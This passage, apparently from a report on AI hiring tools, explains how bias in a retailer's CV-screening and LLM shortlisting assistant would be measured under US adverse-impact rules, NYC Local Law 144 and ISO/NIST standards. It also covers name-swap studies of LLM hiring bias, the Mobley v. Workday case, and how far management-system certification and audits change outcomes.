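z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

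Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. With 100 applicants of each sex, z is 0.20/0.071, or about 2.8. If sex made no difference to selection, a gap at least this large would occur about 5 times in 1,000. With 10 applicants of each sex, z is about 0.9, and such a gap would occur more than a third of the time.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z | Usual result under the Guidelines |
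|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 | Adverse impact, which the employer has to justify |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | No inference without further evidence |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | Possible adverse impact, despite the ratio |

The result for 100 applicants of each sex means that the chain would have to defend version A, but it does not establish that the chain broke the law. Federal courts often treat a difference of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious, so a court would probably take this one seriously.

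With ten men and ten women, the agencies would not ask the chain to justify the tool on these figures alone. In a similar example in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, which the agencies consider too few selections to show adverse impact. But they can look at a longer period. If the chain hired in ten rounds of this size and selected 6 men and 4 women each time, its totals would match the figures for 100 of each.

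The last row shows why a ratio above 0.8 is not a safe harbour. In large samples, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and denies that it permits up to 20% discrimination.

The ratio also changes greatly if it compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. Version A originally rejected 18% of qualified people with a career gap and 9% of those without one, so it selected 82% and 91%. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, although the tool rejected people with a gap twice as often. In the agencies' own example, employers reject anyone with an arrest record. If that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others, the ratio of selection rates is about 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact.

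To defend version A under the Guidelines, the chain would need to validate it. For instance, it could show that people with higher scores later perform better in the job. This is hard to do well because the chain has no performance records for the applicants it rejected. The chain could also show that the tool tests a representative part of the work, or that it measures a characteristic needed for the job.

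The Guidelines normally assess the hiring process as a whole first, so the agencies would usually not act against version A if later interviews balanced the final hires. A private lawsuit would still be possible. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed employees who had failed a test with a disparate impact to challenge it even though the employer's final promotions were balanced. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so the chain would have to check other laws for those.

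### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates without accounting for who is qualified. A second measure compares how likely selected men and selected women are to be qualified. A third compares how often the tool makes each kind of error for men and for women. All three seem like reasonable definitions of fairness, but they usually conflict.

Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), set out the relationship between them:

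FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is qualified. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects.

The formula follows from counting applicants. Of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the tool selects pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every qualified applicant selected, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. The false positive rate is the number of unqualified applicants selected divided by the number of all unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N.

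Suppose version A has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both sexes, but half of the male applicants and only a quarter of the female applicants are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 200 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

Qualified men and women have the same chance of selection, and selected men and women are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified man is three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman, and the impact ratio is 0.5. If the chain raised the women's false positive rate to 0.20 without changing their false negative rate, 150 unqualified women would be selected, and only 57% of the selected women would be qualified. If it selected 500 women to match the number of men, at least half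 of them would be unqualified.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict between the measures unless the tool makes no errors or the groups have equal base rates, so someone has to choose which measure matters most. US law also restricts the remedies. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

The base rates may be wrong. If past recruiters underrated women, the records will show fewer qualified women than there were, and every measure that relies on those records will contain the same error. The four-fifths rule avoids this problem because it does not require a judgement about who was qualified.

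### New York City requires a published ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use such software to have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

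For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample median. The results must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The federal Guidelines don't require combinations, so a check that follows them could miss a tool that treats black women worse than both black men and white women.

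Comparing rates at the median score can hide a disparity at the actual cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If 30 men and 18 women score at least 70, the chain's cut-off, the ratio there is 0.60. An auditor who treated version A as a scoring tool could accurately report 0.92.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although the figure might help an applicant bring a claim under another law. The city therefore relies on publicity, which works only if employers publish their ratios.

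Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used covered software. But employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and one with a poor audit result has a reason to decide that it isn't. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), found that the law also left unclear who counted as an independent auditor.

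The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city agency had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

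### What the bias standards measure

ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, is one of three documents from standards bodies that deal directly with bias. It describes how bias can enter an AI system through human assumptions, data and design choices, and explains several fairness measures, including comparisons of selection rates and of error rates. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so an organisation can use it to choose a measure but not to show that it has passed a test.

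ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, describes how an organisation can treat unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life, such as by rebalancing training data, changing how a model learns or adjusting its outputs. It covers classification and regression, which means predicting a category or a number. That includes Version A but not Version B's written assessments, although the chain could apply some of the methods to the shortlist.

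The European draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, and the joint committee JTC 21 is writing it to support the AI Act. Of the three, it matters most to the chain because it could eventually have legal effect. But it is a general standard for systems as different as exam marking and CV screening, and requirements for managing bias do not necessarily set a maximum disparity.

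None of the three sets a number, such as 0.8, that the chain's tool must reach, so the chain still has to decide how large a difference it will accept. They help it choose a measure, find the causes of a difference and record what it did. A universal limit would be hard to write because, as the fairness formula shows, a limit on one measure can force a tool to do worse on another.

Measuring the difference also requires data on the groups being compared. A European employer might not know its applicants' ethnic origin, and the GDPR gives such information special protection. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process it, under strict conditions, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias.

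### Why version B has no plain selection rate

Each of these ratios requires a group of applicants and a count of those selected. With version A, the chain applies one cut-off to everyone. With version B, a recruiter might ask for the five best candidates in Leeds, then for "someone with more energy", then for a comparison of two people. It is unclear which of these requests counts as a selection.

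The chain could log every request and count a person as selected whenever the assistant recommends them. Even then, adding up the results can mislead. Suppose the assistant chooses five people for each of two stores:

| Store | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1.00 |
| York | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1.00 |
| Together | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 5 of 85 (5.9%) | 0.47 |

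Men and women have equal chances at each store, but the combined ratio is far below 0.8 because more women applied where competition was stiffer. Balanced totals can also hide a bias at each store. Analysing the stores separately solves that problem but leaves samples too small for a reliable test. Version A can have this problem if stores use different cut-offs, but with version B every request may create a new pool and a new criterion.

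The assistant's text can also cause harm that selection rates don't measure. It might recommend equal numbers of men and women but describe the men as decisive and the women as helpful. A recruiter who reads those descriptions may interview more of the men.

### What happens when researchers swap the names

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a language model the same CV with different names, so that any systematic difference in the results must come from the name. Economists have long tested employers in the same way by sending them fictitious applications.

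In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. For example, a fall from 30% to 27% gives a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule but could affect many people at a large employer.

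Direct comparisons between candidates can produce larger effects. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the man in 43.1%, so men were selected at 0.76 times the rate of women. When the models rated each CV alone, the difference was negligible. The same model might therefore look biased or unbiased depending on whether it ranks candidates together or scores them one at a time.

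The text accompanying a CV can also affect whether a model discriminates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in plain tests but failed when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black over white candidates and women over men.

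An earlier experiment found the opposite bias on both race and sex. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank documents by how closely they match a job description. They favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11.1%. The studies used different kinds of model, names and tasks, so their results may not contradict one another. But an employer cannot assume it knows which group a language model will favour. AI companies have also released several generations of models since these tests, and the results may not hold for the model the chain rents today.

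A name swap tests whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of their apparent sex or race, which is close to intentional discrimination. In the EU, a difference in treatment caused by a woman's name could be direct discrimination, regardless of what the chain intended. In the United States, it's less clear whose intent would count when neither the chain nor the AI company wanted the difference.

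The method cannot detect most disparate impact. If version B marks down everyone with a career gap, swapping Emma for James on the same CV will not change the result, even if the rule excludes many more women than men. The chain would also need a test that runs the assistant repeatedly on a realistic set of applications, with fixed requests, and compares the outcomes for men and women.

Having a recruiter make the final choice may not remove the bias. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

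### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model as fair?

If an outside body certified an AI company's model as fair, this could spare others in the supply chain much of this work. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis et al., 2025) argues against this possibility, concluding that existing definitions of fairness either do not extend logically to a general-purpose model or are impractical to satisfy. A fairness measure needs a defined decision, a population and a set of groups. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, affects different people in each, and works with text that may reveal a person's background indirectly. Even after names are removed, for example, the text may still mention clubs and schools or contain telling turns of phrase.

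Experiments also suggest that a general fairness test predicts little about how biased a model will be in a specific use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum et al., 2025) compared common bias tests with more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories and language exercises. Models that did well on the common tests were not reliably less biased in the realistic tasks.

The best counterargument comes from Karvonen and Marks, who identified directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced the difference in interview rates, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5, including in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. A developer may therefore be able to reduce a known kind of bias across many situations without testing each one.

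That would support a limited certificate. An assessor could confirm that a particular model, used with particular instructions to shortlist candidates for shop jobs, kept differences between named groups below a stated limit. The certificate would not cover untested groups or a disparity caused by career gaps. The impossibility argument is a convincing objection to certifying a model as fair for every purpose, but it is not a reason for the chain to skip testing its own assistant. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing in context and holding developers responsible.

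### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability based on unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and would not need the validation studies in the Guidelines. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice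 caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well.

This reading would make version A much easier to defend, since a tool that scores experience and qualifications has a plausible connection with the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires, especially when the employer cannot explain why software rejected someone.

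The Justice Department has a point about incentives, because an employer that looks only at the ratio may be tempted to adjust results by group. But disparate-impact law can also lead an employer to make a neutral improvement, such as no longer reading employment dates. And software can exclude people without anyone intending it, so a test of intent would miss much of what can go wrong with version A.

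Other agencies have followed. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

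Title VII remains in force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Applicants and state agencies can still bring claims. Without the Guidelines, employers would lose an officially recognised way of proving that a tool is job-related, but they would still have to prove it if sued. National Law Review therefore advises them to keep their validation records.

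States are also adding their own duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notice to workers, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado and Texas have passed AI laws too.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of AI hiring tools is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday supplies software to employers and does not hire the applicants itself, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, the software company behind version A could be liable as well as the retail chain.

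In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. More than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The federal retreat affects the age claims less, because they fall under a separate statute that the Justice Department's opinion expressly does not cover.

The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. It argues that employers configure the features differently and make their own decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched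 on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. But they show how much depends on records. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday contends that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. Without data on who applied, which tool scored them and what happened next, neither side can calculate even the simple ratio the chain worked out for version A.

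## Voluntary management standards and what their certificates show

Mobley's case against Workday depends partly on records that neither side has. A management standard is meant to prevent such gaps by requiring an organisation to decide in advance who is responsible for its AI, what they check and what they write down. The retail chain can adopt one voluntarily and pay an outside body to certify its management system.

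The main voluntary management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2023). It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse parts of its existing management system. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so it sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio.

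### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

Suppose the chain applies the standard to version B, the assistant it built on a rented language model. It first decides which activities its management system will cover and documents that scope. It also has to determine its role, which here is both developer and user of the assistant. The chain could cover the recruiters at head office but not the store managers who use the same assistant, as long as the written scope made this clear.

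Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must commit the chain to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones, and to continually improving the management system. The policy also provides the framework for more specific objectives, such as giving qualified applicants the same chance of being shortlisted whether or not they have a career gap.

Next, the chain sets criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", which ISO/IEC 42001 requires but doesn't supply. Suppose the chain sets a limit of 3 percentage points on how much more often the assistant may overlook qualified applicants with a career gap than other qualified applicants. It tests the assistant with a fixed set of requests on old applications and finds a difference of 7 points, so it has to act. A competitor with a 10-point limit could find the same difference and do nothing, and both companies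 could obtain a certificate.

The standard's definition of risk is also broader than the one used in product safety. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The organisation looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, but it must also assess consequences for individuals and societies, so the chain can't consider only what a lawsuit would cost it.

A separate impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. For version B, the chain would consider an applicant whom the assistant wrongly describes as dismissed, and a recruiter who sends rejection emails without reading them. The chain can use the findings in its risk assessment.

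The chain then chooses its controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It checks them against the standard's Annex A in case it has missed any it needs. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the annex, under nine objectives.

| Subject of the controls | Number | What the chain might do for version B |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review its AI policy every year |
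| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record which model, data and software the assistant uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Document the effects on applicants |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test each new version and log recruiters' requests |
| Data | 5 | Record where the test applications came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Tell applicants how to report a problem |
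| Use of AI | 3 | Limit the assistant to shortlisting for shop jobs |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the AI company on notice of model updates |

Annex A is a reference list, so the chain may omit controls it does not need and add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, where it must justify each control it includes or leaves out. This is one of the most useful documents in the system for an outsider, because it lists what the chain has committed to do.

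Suppose the chain hides employment dates from the assistant, as it did with version A, and a repeat test shows a difference of only 2 points. The repeat test matters because, according to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

Once the system is running, the chain has to monitor it, carry out internal audits and report the results to top management. Suppose an internal auditor discovers that the AI company updated its model in May and nobody repeated the career-gap test. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The chain must run the test and find out why nobody repeated it after the update. If the update notice reached the IT department but not the recruitment team, the chain should change who receives the notices and later check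 that the change worked.

### The documents around ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It helps an organisation design the process that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, from assigning responsibilities to identifying and treating risks. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) does the same for impact assessments. It covers when to carry them out, who should approve them and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. It also includes a template and an annex on aligning an impact assessment with other assessments, so the chain could build on the assessment it made under the GDPR.

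Both documents give guidance and set no requirements, so an auditor can't certify a company against them. ISO/IEC 42006 does contain requirements, but they apply to the certifiers.

In March 2026, CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing the text, but this did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity will attach to separate standards that JTC 21 is drafting, including EN 18286 on quality management. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will have done much of the work towards compliance but won't have the presumption. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, tells potential clients that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

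### NIST's framework has no certificate

The main American counterpart is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It covers every sector and organises the work into four functions.

Govern covers culture, policies and the division of responsibility across the whole organisation. For example, the chain might give one manager the authority to switch off version B. Map means understanding the setting in which a system operates and identifying the risks there, such as recruiters trusting a fluent summary without opening the CV. Measure means analysing and tracking those risks, for example by counting unsupported claims in a sample of 500 summaries. Manage means setting priorities and acting on them. If the measured error rate is too high, the chain could require the assistant to quote the CV or withdraw the summaries.

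NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes in general terms. One subcategory under the govern function bases the amount of risk management on "the organization's risk tolerance". NIST matches this subcategory to the clauses on risk assessment and treatment in ISO/IEC 42001. Under both documents, the organisation therefore decides how much risk is acceptable.

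Anyone can claim to follow the NIST framework without asking NIST. A consultant can assess a company against it, but there is no official certificate, and Sigman (2025) notes in *ISO 42001* that the framework has no internationally accepted certification either. Sigman's employer, Schellman, sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits and so benefits from the comparison, but it is accurate. A company that describes itself as aligned with NIST may have evidence for every subcategory, or may only have copied the framework's four headings into a policy document. A buyer can find out which by asking for the measurements behind a few named subcategories. Some American states have given the framework legal weight even though it has no certificate.

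The framework is also changing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it is unclear how much of that material will survive the instruction. NIST has also continued to add profiles, which apply the framework to a particular field. It published one for generative AI in 2024, and in April 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for another on critical infrastructure. Companies that claim to follow the framework should say which version they mean.

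### Inside a certification audit

If the chain wants a certificate for its ISO/IEC 42001 system, it hires a certifier, preferably an accredited one. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. The certifier cannot advise the chain on AI management or carry out its internal audits, since it would be checking its own work.

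The audit's length depends mainly on the organisation's size. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, bases the length on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as sensitive uses, complex systems and outside suppliers.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the scope, policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability to see whether this chain of documents is ready. According to Sigman, this takes one or two days. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit at this stage that usually takes two days and includes a discussion with top management about the business's aims.

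In the second stage, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. Sigman says this typically takes one to three weeks. The auditors interview people, watch them work and look at records. For version B, they might ask a recruiter to show how she checks a summary against a CV, and ask the IT team for the results of tests run after the last model update.

They can't examine everything, so they take samples. Suppose recruiters must record a check for every shortlist, and the auditors choose n shortlists at random from a large number. If a share q of all the shortlists lacks the record, the probability that the sample contains no failures is

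(1 − q)ⁿ

If the auditors sample 30 shortlists, they have a 21% chance of finding no failures when the failure rate is 5%, and a 74% chance when it is 1%. At 1%, they would need to sample about 300 shortlists to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure. A sample of 30 can reveal that recruiters routinely skip the check but will probably miss an occasional lapse. It also shows only whether recruiters recorded a check, and a recruiter can record one without having read the CV.

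A client can tell the certifier that source code, raw data or other records are too confidential to share. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must then decide whether it can still audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access.

The quality of the audit also depends on who does it. An auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. One year of AI-related work seems little preparation for judging whether a bias test for a language model is well designed. During a transition period that can last until the end of 2027, team leaders can substitute experience of three information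 security audits for experience of three AI management audits.

Auditors classify each nonconformity they find as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. If the chain had never assessed the assistant's effects on applicants, that would probably be major, whereas one missing signature would be minor. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. The Swiss certifier SQS sets a deadline for corrections and won't issue or extend a certificate without them, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

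The certificate normally lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for a shorter surveillance visit, focusing on how the system operates and rechecking a sample of the Annex A controls. Renewal requires a full audit. The AI company behind version B may replace its model several times between visits, so for most of the year the chain's own tests are the only protection against a harmful update.

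### What a real certificate covers

ServiceNow, an American company that sells business software with AI agents, publishes the scope of its certificate. The certificate covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including agents, tools and utilities that use ServiceNow's own models or other companies' models. It covers ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", in accordance with version 1.0 of its statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

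Under this wording, the auditors certified the management system behind the agents, not the agents themselves. If an agent runs on another company's model, the certificate covers how ServiceNow manages that model but not how the other company trained it. The stated roles don't include "AI customer", the standard's term for an organisation that uses AI, so readers have no reason to assume that the certificate covers, for example, software ServiceNow might use to screen its own job applicants. Without the statement of applicability, outsiders can't tell which of the 38 controls ServiceNow adopted.

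Some scopes are much narrower. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, gives a sample scope statement for a company that uses one cloud platform to check and report sales and marketing data. The scope covers only the operations managers of the sales and marketing teams. With a scope like this, a large company could truthfully announce that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while the rest of its AI remained outside the certified management system.

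Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced its certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman issued it, with accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" as part of that framework. The announcement doesn't give the certificate's scope but links it to the company's Trust Center, where readers can find the certificate. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs users of its consumer products to a different page. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), names the standard and a date but no products.

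If version B ran on a Claude model, the chain would need the certificate to check whether it covered the service the chain was renting. Even if it did, the certificate would be evidence that Anthropic had a process for testing its models, not of how any model had performed. To help prevent this confusion, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. The chain could therefore tell applicants that its own management system was certified, but it couldn't put a certification mark on the assistant.

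### Does certification change outcomes?

There is no direct evidence yet that ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm from AI. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls even the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The best available substitute is research on older standards with the same structure.

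Selection can bias any such study. If well-run companies are more likely to seek certificates, certified companies will do better even when certification has no effect. An effective standard can also look useless if companies in trouble seek certificates to placate a regulator. Other companies seek them because customers require it. Microsoft, for example, requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk AI uses, according to Sigman. Researchers therefore try to compare certified companies with similar ones that have no certificate.

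In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. Matching can't account for differences that the data do not record, such as the quality of management, so part of the apparent benefit may come from differences that existed before certification.

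A certified company might also grow because of the certificate itself rather than better work. Terlaak and King examined an 11-year panel of American factories in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). Certified factories grew faster, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate worked mainly as a signal to buyers, which would help the retailer's software supplier but be of no obvious use to a rejected applicant.

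Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, are more relevant because they measure harm to outsiders. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for past emissions, past violations and the decision to seek certification.

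Blackman found no such benefit in Mexico. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (2012) used data from more than 80,000 facilities and matched certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to obtain an ISO 14001 certificate, but afterwards regulators fined them just as often as the comparison plants. One study measured emissions and the other measured fines, but the contrast suggests that a certificate may achieve less where companies want it mainly to relieve outside pressure.

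Research on ISO/IEC 27001 provides less evidence about harm. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca and colleagues, 2022) compared the accounts of 143 certified companies listed in the United States with those of similar companies, and found gains in profitability and labour productivity. Profits are a poor measure of security, since a company can be profitable and still lose its customers' data.

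The most rigorous evidence concerns the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, and its auditors measured pollution, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine a management system. But certifiers of AI management systems also depend on fees from clients who choose them, and accreditation is a weaker safeguard than random assignment.

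### The breast implants that passed their audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. European law required an outside body to approve and monitor the company's quality system, and PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

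The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but they had to act if evidence suggested a device did not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

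PIP was an extreme case of deliberate fraud, and one case is not enough to estimate how often audits fail. But it shows a weakness in any audit that relies on documents and announced visits, because the auditors see what the client has prepared. ISO/IEC 42001 audits also follow an agreed plan, and the standard does not require auditors to test the AI system. If the chain kept neat records of career-gap tests it had never run, the auditors might notice inconsistencies, but they would not discover the real difference by running the assistant.

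### The case for failures that leave a trail

Supporters of management standards can accept all this and still argue that the system is worth having because it makes failures traceable and correctable, even if it does not set a level of safety.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes how this could work for software that decides on loans. A company has set a minimum impact ratio of 0.80, and a test gives 0.65. The failed test is linked to the measure that should have prevented the problem, reweighting the training data. That measure is linked to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of fair lending and the company's policy. Someone investigating the failure can see which safeguard did not work and why the company adopted it.

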